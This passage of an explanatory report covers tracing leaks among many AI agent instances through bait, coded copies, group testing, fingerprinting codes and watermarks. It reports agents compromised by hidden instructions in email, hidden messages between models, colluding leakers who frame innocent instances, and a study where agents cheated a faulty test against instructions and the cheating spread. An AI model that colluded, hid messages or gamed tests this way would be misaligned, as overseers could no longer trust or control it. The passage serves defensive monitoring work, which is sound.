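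Correcting errors also makes chance matches more likely. Fourteen places allow 16,384 patterns, and 15,000 of them either are one of the thousand codewords or differ from one in a single place. A random pattern read from a text that never came from the price file would therefore match some instance about 92% of the time.

Unique strings have a similar problem. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, attaches a 28-character canary string to its private questions and accepts a match with up to about four wrong characters. That tolerance is reasonable for a single string, but if a company gave its instances strings that differed only in a three-digit serial number, one leaked string would match all thousand instances.

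Some newer methods put a code into whatever a model writes. *Look It Up* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026) converts a short identifier into a longer codeword and nudges the model's word choices to carry it, so that even a short text might be traceable. *RMCW* (2026) uses a different family of codes, designed to survive deletions. A company that runs its own models could use such a method to mark each instance's summaries as well as its files. With a hosted model, it would need the provider's help, because the method changes how the model picks each word.

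### Testing in rounds

Suppose the company's best bait is an invented customer, with a website and a phone that somebody has to answer. If a rival calls the number, the bait has leaked. Making a thousand such customers would be impractical, but the company can choose which instances to tell about one.

The company gives the invented customer's details to 500 instances and waits. If the rival calls, the leaker is among those 500; otherwise, it is among the others. The company then invents another customer, tells half of the remaining suspects, and waits again. After ten rounds, the number of suspects has fallen from 1,000 to 500, 250, 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. With coded copies, the company can get the same ten yes-or-no answers in one round.

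Each round needs a new customer, because a late call about an earlier one could be mistaken for a result of the current test. Instances that share a memory store should stay in the same half, so that the bait does not reach the other half. If those instances become the only suspects left, the company would have to separate their memories to narrow the search further.

Halving can also lead the company to accuse an innocent instance if the leaker is not an instance. If the model provider is leaking, for example, the rival will call in every round, whichever half received the bait, and the company will keep the tested half each time until one instance remains. To guard against this, the company can then give new bait to the 999 instances it has cleared but not to the accused one. If that bait surfaces too, the leak is coming from either a source the instances share or another leaker.

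### When silence is weak evidence

Ten rounds are enough only if the leaker passes on every piece of bait it sees. Suppose it passes on half, at random. Before the first round, the chance that the leaker is in the tested half is 1/2. There are two ways to get silence:

- The leaker is in the tested half but did not pass the bait on. The chance of this is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
- The leaker is in the other half. The chance of this is 1/2.

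The total chance of silence is 3/4, which includes a 1/4 chance that the leaker is in the tested half and stays silent. After a silent round, the chance that the leaker is in the tested half is therefore 1/4 ÷ 3/4 = 1/3. If the company keeps testing the same half, further silent rounds lower the chance to 1/5, 1/9, 1/17 and 1/33, so it takes five silent rounds in total to get below 5%.

Testing the same half repeatedly is slow. In a common alternative, described in *Noisy (Binary) Searching* (2021), the investigator keeps a weight for every suspect and updates it after each result. Equal starting weights often work well even when the true probabilities are unknown. The next test should go to a group with about half of the total weight, which may not be half of the suspects. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) attributes a version of this rule to Horstein, who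 used it to send a number over an unreliable channel.

Here is how four rounds might go if the company divides its thousand instances into four groups of 250.

| Result | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Round 1: bait to groups 1 and 2, silence | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Round 2: bait to groups 1 and 3, silence | 1/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 |
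| Round 3: bait to group 4, silence | 1/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 |
| Round 4: bait to groups 2 and 3, rival calls | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

After round 2, a company that treated silence as proof of innocence would have wrongly blamed group 4. The call in round 4 clears groups 1 and 4 completely, because only an instance that received the bait could have leaked it.

*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) considers a simpler approach: repeating each question several times and taking the majority answer. This suits tests that can give both false positives and false negatives. It would be a mistake here, because one call about an invented customer is stronger evidence than any number of tests that draw no call.

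If the leaker passes on half of what it sees, each round provides at most log₂ 1.25, or about 0.32, of the information in a clean yes-or-no answer. Finding one leaker in a thousand this way takes at least 31 rounds on average. The company can do better by inventing two customers for each round and telling each half of the agents about a different one. Any call then shows which half contains the leaker, and a round without a call makes neither half more suspect. Half the rounds produce a call on average, so the ten halvings take about 20 rounds.

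Other tests can also produce false matches. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) tried to trace a stranger's agent to a customer account at the company hosting its model. An investigator plants something for the agent to read, and the hosting company searches its logs from around that time. A unique reference code identifies the session if it reaches the log intact, but the agent's software may remove or reword it. Chocron and colleagues therefore also gave a web page five ordinary properties, such as a certain layout or style, and searched the logs for that combination.

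| Properties required for a match | Marked pages found | Unmarked pages matched by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| 5 of 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% |

The marked pages were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. Even at these rates, if each of a thousand innocent instances had read one page, the looser rule would match about 106 of them and the stricter rule about 20. Repeating the test with new properties would help. If the results of three rounds were independent, about one innocent instance would match in all three under the looser rule, and the right instance would do so 91% of the time. The results may not be independent, since some instances may read similar pages every day.

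### Several independent leakers

More than one instance may be compromised, for example if an email with hidden instructions reached three of them. *Group testing* is the mathematics of finding several targets by testing groups. Robert Dorfman founded it in 1943, when the US Army was screening recruits for syphilis. He proposed mixing blood from many men and testing the mixture, so that one negative result would clear them all. In a fleet, the group is the set of instances that receive a piece of bait, and the test is positive if the bait surfaces. The standard results assume that one leaker's behaviour does not affect another's, so finding leakers who compare copies requires different methods.

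Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019), in *Group Testing*, explain how to calculate the minimum number of tests. There are C(1000, 3) = 166,167,000 ways to choose three leakers from a thousand instances, and each must produce a different pattern of results. Since 27 yes-or-no tests give only about 134 million patterns and 28 give about 268 million, at least 28 tests are needed. In general, finding *k* leakers among *n* instances takes at least log₂ C(*n*, *k*) tests, which is about 27.3 here. With only 27 tests, no method can find the right three more than 81% of the time.

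Repeated halving comes fairly close to the minimum:

1. Give bait to every suspect. If nothing surfaces, stop.
2. Give new bait to half of the suspects. If it surfaces, keep that half, and otherwise keep the other half. Repeat until one instance is left.
3. Remove that instance from the fleet and start again with all the others.

Each leaker takes at most eleven tests to find, and one last test confirms that none remain. Three leakers therefore require at most 34 tests, and the company does not need to know the number of leakers beforehand.

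If a test takes a week, though, 34 tests in a row take about eight months. Dorfman's original method needs more tests but only two rounds. The company splits the fleet into 55 groups of about 18, gives each group its own bait, and then tests each instance in the groups whose bait surfaced. With three leakers, that takes about 110 tests but only two weeks.

These figures assume that every leaker passes on all the bait it receives. If each leaker ignores half of the bait, a group with one leaker leaks nothing half the time, and a group with two leaks nothing a quarter of the time. *Adaptive group testing as channel coding with feedback* (2012) calls this the dilution model, because extra healthy blood can similarly hide an infected sample. *Boolean Compressed Sensing and Noisy Group Testing* (2009) shows that a number of tests proportional to *K* log *N* / (1 − *u*)² is enough, where *K* is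 the number of leakers, *N* is the size of the fleet and *u* is the chance that a leaker ignores the bait. At *u* = 1/2, this is four times as many tests as when leakers never ignore bait.

The extra tests don't have to require many extra rounds. *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing* (2018) studies a simpler model, in which every group that contains leakers has the same chance of staying silent. In that model, three rounds are enough to approach the theoretical minimum number of tests for very large fleets.

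### Instances that end before round two

Testing in rounds works only while the suspects are still running. Suppose bait given to 500 instances surfaces, and 250 of them finish their tasks before the second round. The company should first give new bait to all 250 that are still running. If it surfaces, the company can start halving that group. If it does not, the leaker has probably finished, and further rounds would mostly turn up nothing. The 250 that finished remain suspects, and the company can narrow them down only by using the logs or marks they had already received.

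Whatever compromised an instance may outlast it, such as an email that stays in an inbox. In that case, the company could test inboxes instead of instances. It would pick half the inboxes and give bait to whichever instances handle them that week. The search can continue even if no instance lasts longer than an hour.

### Choosing a method

The table compares ways to find one leaker in a thousand. The figures for coded copies assume that the whole text surfaces.

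| Method | Bait needed | Rounds if the leaker passes on everything | Average rounds if it passes on half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique secrets | 1,000 per round | 1 | 2 |
| Coded copies | One text with 10 two-way variations | 1 | 2 |
| Different bait for each half | 2 per round | 10 | About 20 |
| Bait for one half only | 1 per round | 10 | At least 31 |

Unique secrets are usually the best choice, since software can make a thousand fake keys almost as easily as ten. Coded copies are better for a document that a thief would read or publish, if a long excerpt is likely to surface. Testing in rounds makes sense when bait is hard to make, the instances or the cause will persist across rounds, and the leaker acts often. The company can also reduce the number of rounds by using more baits in each. With ten different baits per round, it can split the fleet into ten groups and finish in three clean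 rounds, and with 32 it can finish in two.

The less often the leaker acts, the longer each round has to last. If it leaks at random about once a day, passing on all its current bait each time, the company has to wait three days for a 95% chance of seeing a leak. Ten rounds of halving then take a month. The company has only about a 78% chance of getting through all ten without being misled by silence, so it should update each agent's probability of being the leaker after every round and expect to need extra rounds. If the leaker acts once a week, even ten rounds take seven months. If it acts only once, later rounds can't help, so the company needs unique secrets or coded copies in place before the leak.

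## When several leakers work together

If two leakers compare their coded copies before leaking, they can make the company suspect an innocent instance. In the simplest code for the four-instance office, A has 00, B has 01, C has 10 and D has 11. When B and C compare copies, they see that the wording differs in both places, so they can choose either wording in each. They can then publish a version that reads 11, which is D's codeword, although D has leaked nothing.

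An error-correcting code doesn't help. In the five-variation code, B has 01011 and C has 10101, which agree only in the last place. Together they can publish 11111. This differs from D's codeword, 11110, in one place and from B's and C's in two places each, so an investigator would treat the last digit as a copying error and blame D.

Ten two-way variations allow 1,024 patterns. A thousand instances use nearly all of them, so almost any mixture of leaked copies matches the copy given to some instance. Two instances whose copies differ in five places can combine them to make 2⁵ = 32 versions. Two of these are their own, and nearly all of the other 30 belong to innocent instances.

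Unique secrets fail more safely. If B's copy contains one fake key and C's another, B and C can delete both keys, but they can't guess D's sixteen-character key. The company doesn't learn who leaked, but it doesn't accuse the wrong instance either.

Instances can also pool their copies by accident. An honest instance that finds B's and C's copies in the shared memory might merge them into one file whose codeword matches neither.

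### The marking assumption

Codes that survive pooling depend on the *marking assumption* that leakers can see and change a mark only where their copies differ. Where all their copies agree, the mark looks like ordinary text, so they leave it alone. In the example above, B and C could not have changed the final 1 because both copies had it.

*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) gives the example of a film distributor that hides one letter of a codeword in each scene of every reviewer's copy. Reviewers who work together can take each scene from any of their copies, but they can't make a scene with a letter that none of them received. A good code lets the distributor identify at least one of them, but it can't guarantee that the distributor will find them all, because they may leak one reviewer's copy unedited. *Optimal symmetric Tardos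 traitor tracing schemes* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2018) therefore counts a trace as successful if it names at least one leaker and nobody innocent.

A small office can get this result against two leakers by giving each pair of instances a shared decoy. Four instances form six pairs, so the company makes six fake keys and puts each one in both members' copies. If B and C delete every key that differs between their copies, the key they share remains, and when someone uses it, the company can narrow the search to B and C. A thousand instances would need 499,500 keys, with 999 in each copy. Three leakers could defeat the method by deleting every key that isn't in all three of their copies, because each key is missing from at least one of them.

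The marking assumption fails more easily for text than for film. A leaker who has a language model reword the whole document also changes the places where the copies agree. Address-checking software that turns every "St." into "Street" can do the same damage even when nobody is trying to hide anything. A longer code can allow for some missing marks, but no code works if all of them are gone.

### Boneh–Shaw codes

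In 1998 the computer scientists Dan Boneh and James Shaw published a code designed to withstand leakers pooling their copies. *Robust Fingerprint of Location Trajectories Under Differential Privacy* (Jiang, Yilmaz and Ayday, 2022) describes a version for four users, who correspond to the four instances here. It uses nine variations, each with two options, arranged in three blocks.

| Instance | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
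|---|---|---|---|
| A (user one) | 111 | 111 | 111 |
| B (user two) | 000 | 111 | 111 |
| C (user three) | 000 | 000 | 111 |
| D (user four) | 000 | 000 | 000 |

Suppose a leaked copy reads 001-011-111. Jiang and colleagues' simple rule is to accuse the user corresponding to the first block with a majority of 1s. Block 2 is the first such block, so the investigator accuses user two, B.

Under the marking assumption, however, A must have taken part, because only A's copy has any 1s in block 1. A and C could have made the whole string without B, since their copies differ throughout the first two blocks and agree in the third. The simple rule could therefore lead the company to accuse an innocent instance and miss A, the one instance it can be sure took part.

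Only B's bits differ between blocks 1 and 2, so the evidence against B has to come from comparing those blocks. A has 1s in both, and C and D have 0s in both. If the company scatters the nine positions through the document in a secret order, leakers working without B can't tell block 1 positions from block 2 positions. Any 1s they leave should therefore fall about equally in both blocks, and a large excess in block 2 would implicate B.

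Blocks of three are too short for any excess to mean much. The leaked copy has three 1s in the first two blocks, and if they had fallen at random, there would be a 50% chance of at least two landing in block 2. Longer blocks make the comparison useful. If each block had 100 positions, and the leaked copy had 30 ones in block 1 and 70 in block 2, the chance of a split this uneven without B would be less than one in a million.

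This makes the code very long. A thousand instances need 999 blocks, or 99,900 positions at 100 per block. Boneh and Shaw also found a shorter construction, but its length grows with the fourth power of the number of leakers, so planning for twice as many leakers makes the code sixteen times as long.

### Tardos codes

In 2003 the mathematician Gábor Tardos published a random code whose length grows only with the square of the number of leakers. It works in four steps.

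1. **Choose a secret bias for each position.** The bias *p* is the chance that an instance's copy has a 1 there. The company draws an angle *r* at random between 0 and 90 degrees, leaving out a narrow margin at each end, and sets *p* = sin² *r*. This makes biases near 0 and 1 more common than those in the middle.
2. **Give each instance random bits.** At a position with a bias of 0.1, about a tenth of the instances get a 1 and the rest get a 0.
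3. **Score every instance when a copy surfaces.** In the original version, only positions where the leaked copy has a 1 count. An instance that also has a 1 there gains √((1 − *p*)/*p*) points, and one that has a 0 loses √(*p*/(1 − *p*)).
4. **Accuse every instance whose total passes a threshold.**

| Bias towards 1 | Leak has 1, instance has 1 | Leak has 1, instance has 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +3 | −0.33 |
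| 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 0.9 | +0.33 | −3 |

Sharing a rare 1 with the leaked copy is much stronger evidence than sharing a common one, so it earns more points. An innocent instance gains nothing on average. At a bias of 0.1, it has a one-in-ten chance of gaining 3 points and a nine-in-ten chance of losing a third of a point, which cancel out.

Leakers can't keep all their scores that low. Wherever all their copies have a 1, they must publish a 1 under the marking assumption, and each of their scores rises. Where their copies differ, they can choose what to publish, but when the biases are drawn this way, the gains and losses from those choices cancel on average. Their combined score rises by about 1/π, or 0.32, points per position, whatever strategy they use.

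The biases have to stay secret. Furon and Pérez-Freire (2009), in *Worst case attacks against binary probabilistic traitor tracing codes*, find that leakers who know the biases can adapt their choices at each position, which makes tracing harder, though still possible in theory. They also find that simple strategies, such as publishing whichever version most of the leakers have, are far from the worst attacks a code may face, so a company that tests its code only against majority voting will overestimate how well it can trace leakers.

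### How long the code has to be

The original length is

100*c*² ⌈ln(1/*ε*)⌉

Here *c* is the largest number of leakers the company plans for, and *ε* is the acceptable chance of accusing one particular innocent instance. The brackets mean that the natural logarithm is rounded up. For three leakers and a chance of one in a million, ln(1,000,000) is about 13.8, which rounds up to 14, so the code needs 100 × 9 × 14 = 12,600 positions. In a fleet of a thousand, this keeps the chance of accusing at least one innocent instance below 0.1%.

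The threshold is 20*c* ⌈ln(1/*ε*)⌉, or 840 points in this example. The three leakers' scores should total about 4,000, so at least one of them should score more than 1,300. An innocent instance's score has a standard deviation of at most √12,600, or about 112 points, so the threshold is at least seven standard deviations above the average innocent score. A margin this wide suggests that a shorter code would be enough.

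Later work has mostly focused on reducing the factor of 100. In *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues reduced it to about 39.5 for large groups of leakers, partly by accepting a higher chance of missing all of them. Oded Blayer and Tamir Tassa proved that 85 is enough for any group of two or more. Laarhoven and de Weger combined that analysis with a newer score that also counts positions where the leaked copy has a 0.

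| Analysis | Factor | Group size it covers | Positions for three leakers at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tardos | 100 | Accounts differ | 12,600 |
| Blayer and Tassa | 85 | Two or more | About 10,570 |
| Škorić and colleagues | About 39.5 | Large groups | Does not apply |
| Laarhoven and de Weger | 23.79 | Two or more | About 2,960 |
| Laarhoven and de Weger | About 4.93 | Very large groups | Does not apply |

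Sources disagree about when the first row applies. Škorić and colleagues write that Tardos's proof covers seven or more leakers, while Laarhoven and de Weger write that it covers two or more. A company planning for three leakers can avoid the question by using the factor of 23.79, which also gives a shorter code.

For a large group of *c* leakers, any code made of two-way variations needs at least about 1.39*c*² ln(1/*ε*) positions. Because this minimum grows with the square of *c*, planning for ten leakers instead of three takes about eleven times as many positions.

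### What can carry such a code

A memo with room for ten variations can't carry 2,960. Even a two-hour film is too short. Škorić and colleagues put the capacity of a typical video system at about seven bits a minute, so the film would hold about 840 bits, and 2,960 would take about seven hours.

A customer database with 100,000 records has plenty of room for the marks, since one small variation in every thirtieth record would be enough. A large codebase also has plenty of room, because the company can vary the names of internal variables or the order of functions. Software that tidies addresses or reformats code could remove many of these marks at once, so the company should choose variations that survive routine clean-up.

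Marks also have to fit the data around them. Jiang and colleagues, who studied location records, note that someone walking is unlikely to move a kilometre in ten seconds, so even a leaker with only one copy can spot a point altered that much. They found that Boneh–Shaw and Tardos codes were both vulnerable when attackers used such patterns to find the marks.

Fake records can also carry a code. If Alberta had put a few fake voters in only one party's list, two parties that compared lists could have deleted every name that appeared in just one of them. If the agency had instead invented 3,000 voters and given each to a random selection of recipients, the fake names in each list would have formed a code, with 1 for each name present and 0 for each name absent. Two parties comparing lists would still find the fakes that only one of them had, but the fakes they shared would look like real voters.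 The fakes would make up about 0.1% of the list.

A thief who publishes 200 marked records reveals at most 200 positions. That may be enough to rank the suspects, but it is not enough to meet the guarantee. The company could instead spread one code across about 300 memos with ten variations each. This would work only if the same group leaked nearly all of them, and by then the company would probably have found other evidence.

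### Adding a code to whatever a model writes

Cohen and colleagues designed a method for companies that serve one model to many users. It adds a code to the model's output that withstands pooling. The method builds on a simpler *watermark*, a pattern in the model's word choices that only someone with a secret key can detect. The simpler watermark shows only whether a passage came from the model.

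For a codeword with *L* positions, the company makes 2*L* keys, one for a 0 and one for a 1 at each position. Whenever the model writes a block of text, the software picks a position at random and marks the block with the key for the user's bit at that position. To trace a leaked text, the company tests it with all the keys and fills in as much of the codeword as it can.

If two users splice their texts together, the company finds only keys that it used for at least one of them. If both users have a 1 in the same position, the key for a 0 there won't appear, except with negligible probability. The marking assumption therefore holds even if the users move and edit blocks, as long as enough blocks stay close to the originals.

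Cohen and colleagues prove that their system identifies at least one of up to *c* leakers among *n* users, and no innocent user, except with negligible probability. The guarantee still applies if users put many questions to the model and assemble a text from the answers. The number of recognisable blocks it requires grows in proportion to

*c*² log² *c* × log *n* × *λ*

where a larger *λ* makes failure less likely.

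The proof also needs an *undetectable* watermark, meaning that nobody without the keys can tell marked text from unmarked text. Otherwise leakers might work out which blocks carry the same position and publish only those, so the leaked text would reveal only one bit. Most existing watermarks aren't undetectable in this sense. Without an undetectable watermark, Cohen and colleagues can guarantee a trace only if the leaked text contains nearly everything the model wrote for the leakers.

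If a codeword has 2,960 positions and the software picks one at random for each block, it takes about 25,000 blocks on average for every position to appear. At 30 words a block, that is roughly 750,000 words, longer than *War and Peace*. A code that tolerates missing positions needs fewer blocks per position, but the robust code used in the proof has "very large constants", according to Cohen and colleagues. A single block is still enough to show that the text came from the model, so a company could learn that its fleet wrote a leaked memo without being able to tell which instance did.

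Later work has measured this gap for a single leaker. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, prove that the length of text needed to identify one of *N* users is roughly log *N* divided by the unpredictability of each *token* (a word or part of a word). At the values they measured in three small language models, identifying one of a thousand instances with a one-in-a-million error rate would take about four to six tokens. Their method needs an exact copy of the text, and they leave the problem of edited text open. In a simulation of a more common kind of watermark with 4,096 users, text long enough for the watermark to be detected 99% of the time identified the right user only 28% of the time.

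Janas and colleagues also report that existing methods often need long texts or heavy computation to recover an identifier reliably. Methods for objects that can hold more marks have progressed further. *Beyond Bit Matching* (2026) describes image marks that weaken gradually when leakers average their copies. With four leakers, each one's mark keeps half of its original signal. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) describes marking copies of a model through their responses to certain queries. With more than 2,048 such marks, detection was nearly perfect against three leakers who compared their models' answers.

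### Finding links between agents

Instances have to communicate before they can pool information, and planted facts can reveal this communication. Suppose the company tells only A that its next supplier review is called "Kestrel-58". A week later, B searches the company's files for that name. B has sent nothing outside, but the search shows that information has travelled from A to B. In the worked table, A has no access to the shared memory, so the two must have a connection that the table doesn't list.

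The random number in the name makes coincidence unlikely, but the connection may still be innocent. A may have mentioned the review to a supplier, who then wrote to B. The company should try to find out how the information reached B before deciding that the instances are working together.

If a company gives each of 1,000 instances its own fact, those facts can test all 999,000 possible links from one instance to another. A fact given to A that turns up in B may have passed through C, so the company needs to know when it appeared in each instance to work out the order in which it spread.

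Planted facts are especially useful when messages are hard to recognise. Even if the investigator can't find the message in what A sends, B's later use of the planted name still reveals the link. The TrojanStego models, for example, hid secrets in ordinary-looking text, a practice called *steganography*. Cohen and colleagues note that it is closely related to watermarking, since both put a message into a model's output. They differ in that a hidden message has to escape notice, while a watermark has to survive editing. The company could also have software reword messages between agents, which would disrupt many hidden messages but would also destroy the company's own marks in the wording.

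### A fresh mark for each hop

Suppose agent A receives a marked file and passes it to agent B, which sends it outside the company. When the file surfaces, it still has A's mark, so the company suspects A and may never look at B.

To trace the route, the company has to change the mark each time the file moves. If A sends the file through a message service that the company runs, the service can replace A's mark with a new one before B receives the file, and record the change.

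| Mark in the leaked file | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A's original mark | The file left before the service delivered it to B, or reached B by another route |
| The mark added on delivery to B | The file left after B received it |
| A mark added when B passed it to C | The file left after C received it |

If B receives the same file twice, once from A and once from D, each delivery needs its own mark, not just each instance. The mark can be a document reference or a unique link, for example.

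The service can replace a mark only if it can find the mark. If A sends a summary instead of the file, the old mark is probably gone, so the service has to add a new one to the summary. The service also can't mark anything that travels by a route it doesn't control. For instance, an official message service would not have marked the tokens that OpenAI's test agents shared on their improvised board.

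### Whether the leakers will be few

All these codes require the company to guess in advance the largest number of leakers who might work together. A limit of three may be reasonable for film reviewers, because they risk their careers and have to trust each other. Instances of one model don't have these reasons to keep a group small, and they may all respond to the same message in the same way.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how far cheating, rather than leaking, can spread from one agent's example. Agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the fault, while a cheating agent wrote code that gave the wrong answer needed to pass.

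In teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours. Each network had one planted cheater, 64 planted honest agents and 191 agents free to choose. This time, no cheats were marked as accepted. On the first problem, in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of free agents who cheated rose from 11% (about 21 agents) to 30% (about 57) in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%.

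If 57 instances pooled their copies in the same way, a code planned for three would be far too short. Using the factor of 23.79, the company would need about 1.07 million positions instead of 2,960. Furon and Pérez-Freire warn that a code becomes unreliable once the leakers outnumber the planned maximum. With the original Tardos code, the company would probably accuse nobody, because the 57 leakers would share the same 4,000 or so points, about 70 each, and the threshold is 840. The protection for innocent instances, as Škorić and colleagues define it, holds for a group of any size. But a company that finds no score above the threshold can't conclude that its instances are innocent.

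The figure of 57 may not apply directly to leaks. Cheating helped Vaid's agents pass a test, but leaking a file may not help an agent with its task. Vaid's agents also copied an example without having to cooperate, whereas leakers who pool their copies have to exchange and compare them. If 57 instances each leaked their own copy unchanged, the company would find 57 separate codewords, which would be much easier to deal with than a pooled copy.

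The spread also depended on the model and the task. All the networks used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5, tested separately, never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Warnings from the honest agents kept cheating on the first problem down to 12%, or about 23 agents, still many more than three.

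The July attack on Hugging Face is a more direct reason for doubt because it showed that hundreds of instances can act together through a shared channel. The roughly 700 agents involved were not comparing marked copies either, however.

A company can make large groups of leakers easier to trace by giving each team, rather than each instance, its own codeword. If instances can compare copies only through a shared memory, every instance that uses that memory should receive the same copy, so that they find no differences. In a fleet of a thousand divided into 50 such teams, 57 leakers from three teams then count as three leakers for the code. The leaked copy identifies at least one team, and the company can search that team using logs or rounds of tests. This works only while the teams stay separate, so the company should also plant a different fact in each team and watch for it in the others.

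## Judging an alarm and acting on it

Coleen Rooney's false stories identified the account that was leaking to the press, but she still had to prove in court who had used it. In a post on 9 October 2019, after a five-month test, she named the source as "Rebekah Vardy's account". Vardy sued her for libel.

Rooney's lawyers argued that the word "account" left open who had used the account, since celebrities often have agents who run their social media. In *Vardy v Rooney*, the judge, Warby (2020), ruled that an ordinary reader would take the post as an accusation against Vardy herself, so Rooney had to prove that Vardy was responsible.

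At the trial in May 2022, Vardy argued that her agent, Caroline Watt, might have passed on stories without her knowledge. Watt had access to the account, according to Antoniou's *Libel, social media, and celebrity journalism in the WAG-gate* (2022). The false stories couldn't show which of the two was responsible, because both could have seen them. The court relied heavily on messages between them. After Rooney complained publicly that someone she trusted was leaking, Watt wrote to Vardy that "it wasn't someone she trusted. It was me", as the UK Human Rights Blog's *Vardy 0* (2022) recounts. Rooney won the case. The High Court's official summary of the judgment, *Rebekah Vardy -v- Coleen Rooney* (2022), concludes that Watt probably gave the posts to a journalist, and that Vardy knew about this, condoned it and took an active part.

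A company that finds instance A's codeword in a leaked file knows whose copy leaked, but not necessarily who leaked it, as was true of Rooney in October 2019. The document reader is in Watt's position, since it handles everything A reads and could have leaked the file without A. An outsider may also have written the text that led A to send the file, a possibility with no counterpart in the Rooney case.

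Both women had lost their original messages, and Watt said her phone had fallen into the sea shortly after the court ordered its inspection. The judge found that the losses were deliberate and inferred that the missing messages would have helped Rooney. A company can't draw the same inference when an instance's context disappears at the end of its task, because this happens to honest instances too, but an altered log is more suspicious.

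Rooney's other defence, that publishing the accusation was in the public interest, failed partly because she had given Vardy no chance to respond. A company that suspects an outside service should ask it for an explanation before accusing it publicly. The service may hold logs that the company can't see, as Together AI did when it traced its leak to a coding agent's mistake.

### Innocent explanations

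An honest instance may come into contact with a mark in several ways. The investigator can check each one against the records.

| Explanation | How it happens | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Shared memory | Another instance saved the marked text, and the suspect retrieved it | Did anyone write the text to the memory before the suspect first had it? |
| Security scanner | Software that checks messages or files opened the planted link | Does the request come from a known scanner's address? Does the scanner also open a new link in a file that no agent handles? |
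| Relayed error message | A subagent touched the bait, and its error message carried the token to its parent | Did the check block a subagent's request first? |
| Log reader | An instance that summarises logs found the mark in another instance's records | Had the suspect opened a log that already contained the mark? |
| Staff test | Someone set off the bait to make sure the alert worked | Does the time match the record of tests? |

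Timing rules out many of these explanations. If B wrote C's marked text to the shared memory at 10:00, a copy that surfaced at 09:40 can't have come from that note. It could have come from a note written at 09:30, but the investigator would still have to find out whether anyone retrieved that note before 09:40.

Even if the suspect is innocent, there may still be a real leak. If C found B's token in the shared memory, C has done nothing wrong, but the investigator still needs to find out why B read a file that no task required. Someone who has obtained B's copy could also plant its mark to frame B.

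### A formula for comparing suspects

Sometimes the leaked items have no unique marks, and several suspects held each one. Panagiotis Papadimitriou and Hector Garcia-Molina, in *Data Leakage Detection* (2011), give a formula for how strongly the leaked items implicate each suspect. It rests on three assumptions:

- With probability *p*, whoever has the item guessed it or got it from some other source, without help from any suspect.
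- Otherwise, exactly one of the suspects that held the item leaked it, and each of them is equally likely to have done so.
- How one item got out tells us nothing about how another did.

If *n* suspects held an item, the chance that a particular one of them leaked it is (1 − *p*)/*n*. The chance that this suspect leaked nothing is found by multiplying together its chances of not having leaked each item. Subtracting the result from one gives the chance that it leaked at least one:

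chance of guilt = 1 − the product of [1 − (1 − *p*)/*n*] over all the leaked items the suspect held

Suppose the price file and the supplier contracts both turn up at a rival, and *p* is 0.2. If we ignore the tools and the model provider for now, only A and B held the price file, and only A held the contracts. The chance that one of them leaked the price file is 0.8, or 0.4 each. The chance that A leaked the contracts is 0.8.

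- A: 1 − (0.6 × 0.2) = 0.88
- B: 1 − 0.6 = 0.40

The two figures add up to more than one because A and B may both have leaked. The formula gives this a chance of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If the company is sure there was at most one leaker, it can rule out a joint leak and rescale the other probabilities. A's chance then falls to about 0.82 and B's to about 0.12. The company should decide whether it is looking for one leaker or several before it gives much weight to B's 0.40.

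The choice of suspects makes an even bigger difference. In the worked table of the four-instance office, A, B, the document reader, the email tool and the provider could all read the price file, but only A, the document reader and the provider could read the contracts. With all five included as suspects, A's chance of being guilty falls from 0.88 to 0.38, the same as the document reader's and the provider's, while B and the email tool are at 0.16 each. An investigator who forgot the tools would have been far too confident that A was guilty.

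The value of *p* is often a guess too. A rival might piece together a price list by asking customers, so *p* could easily be 0.5. In the two-suspect version, that would reduce A's chance to about 0.63 and B's to 0.25. The chance of guessing a random sixteen-character key is practically zero, so if only A held the key, the formula gives A a chance of one, but only because it includes no other possible source inside the company.

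### One alarm among ten thousand runs

The formula starts from items that have definitely surfaced, but an alarm inside the fleet, such as a call to a honeytool, can go off when nothing has leaked. The alarm's credibility depends on how many runs by uncompromised agents could have set it off by mistake.

AgentShield raised no false alarms in 485 ordinary runs, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.79%. Suppose a fleet completes 10,000 runs, one of which is compromised. At that rate, the other 9,999 runs would produce about 79 false alarms. Even if the compromised run were certain to raise an alarm, only about 1 in 80 alarms would be real.

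The table repeats the calculation for other rates. The first row is for MELON, a detector that reruns an agent's actions with key data hidden to see whether the agent behaves differently. Rassul and Rashid put MELON's false-alarm rate at 9.28%.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms in 10,000 runs | Chance that a given alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 9.28% | 928 | 0.1% |
| 0.79% | 79 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 50% |
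| 0.001% | 0.1 | 91% |

A result of zero in 485 is compatible with any of the last three rows, so the company can't use it to decide whether to believe an alarm. A tester would need about 38,400 ordinary runs without a false alarm to show, by the same calculation, that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01%. A large fleet might complete that many in a few days, so the company can measure the rate on its own work, but it would have to investigate every alarm in that period to know which were false.

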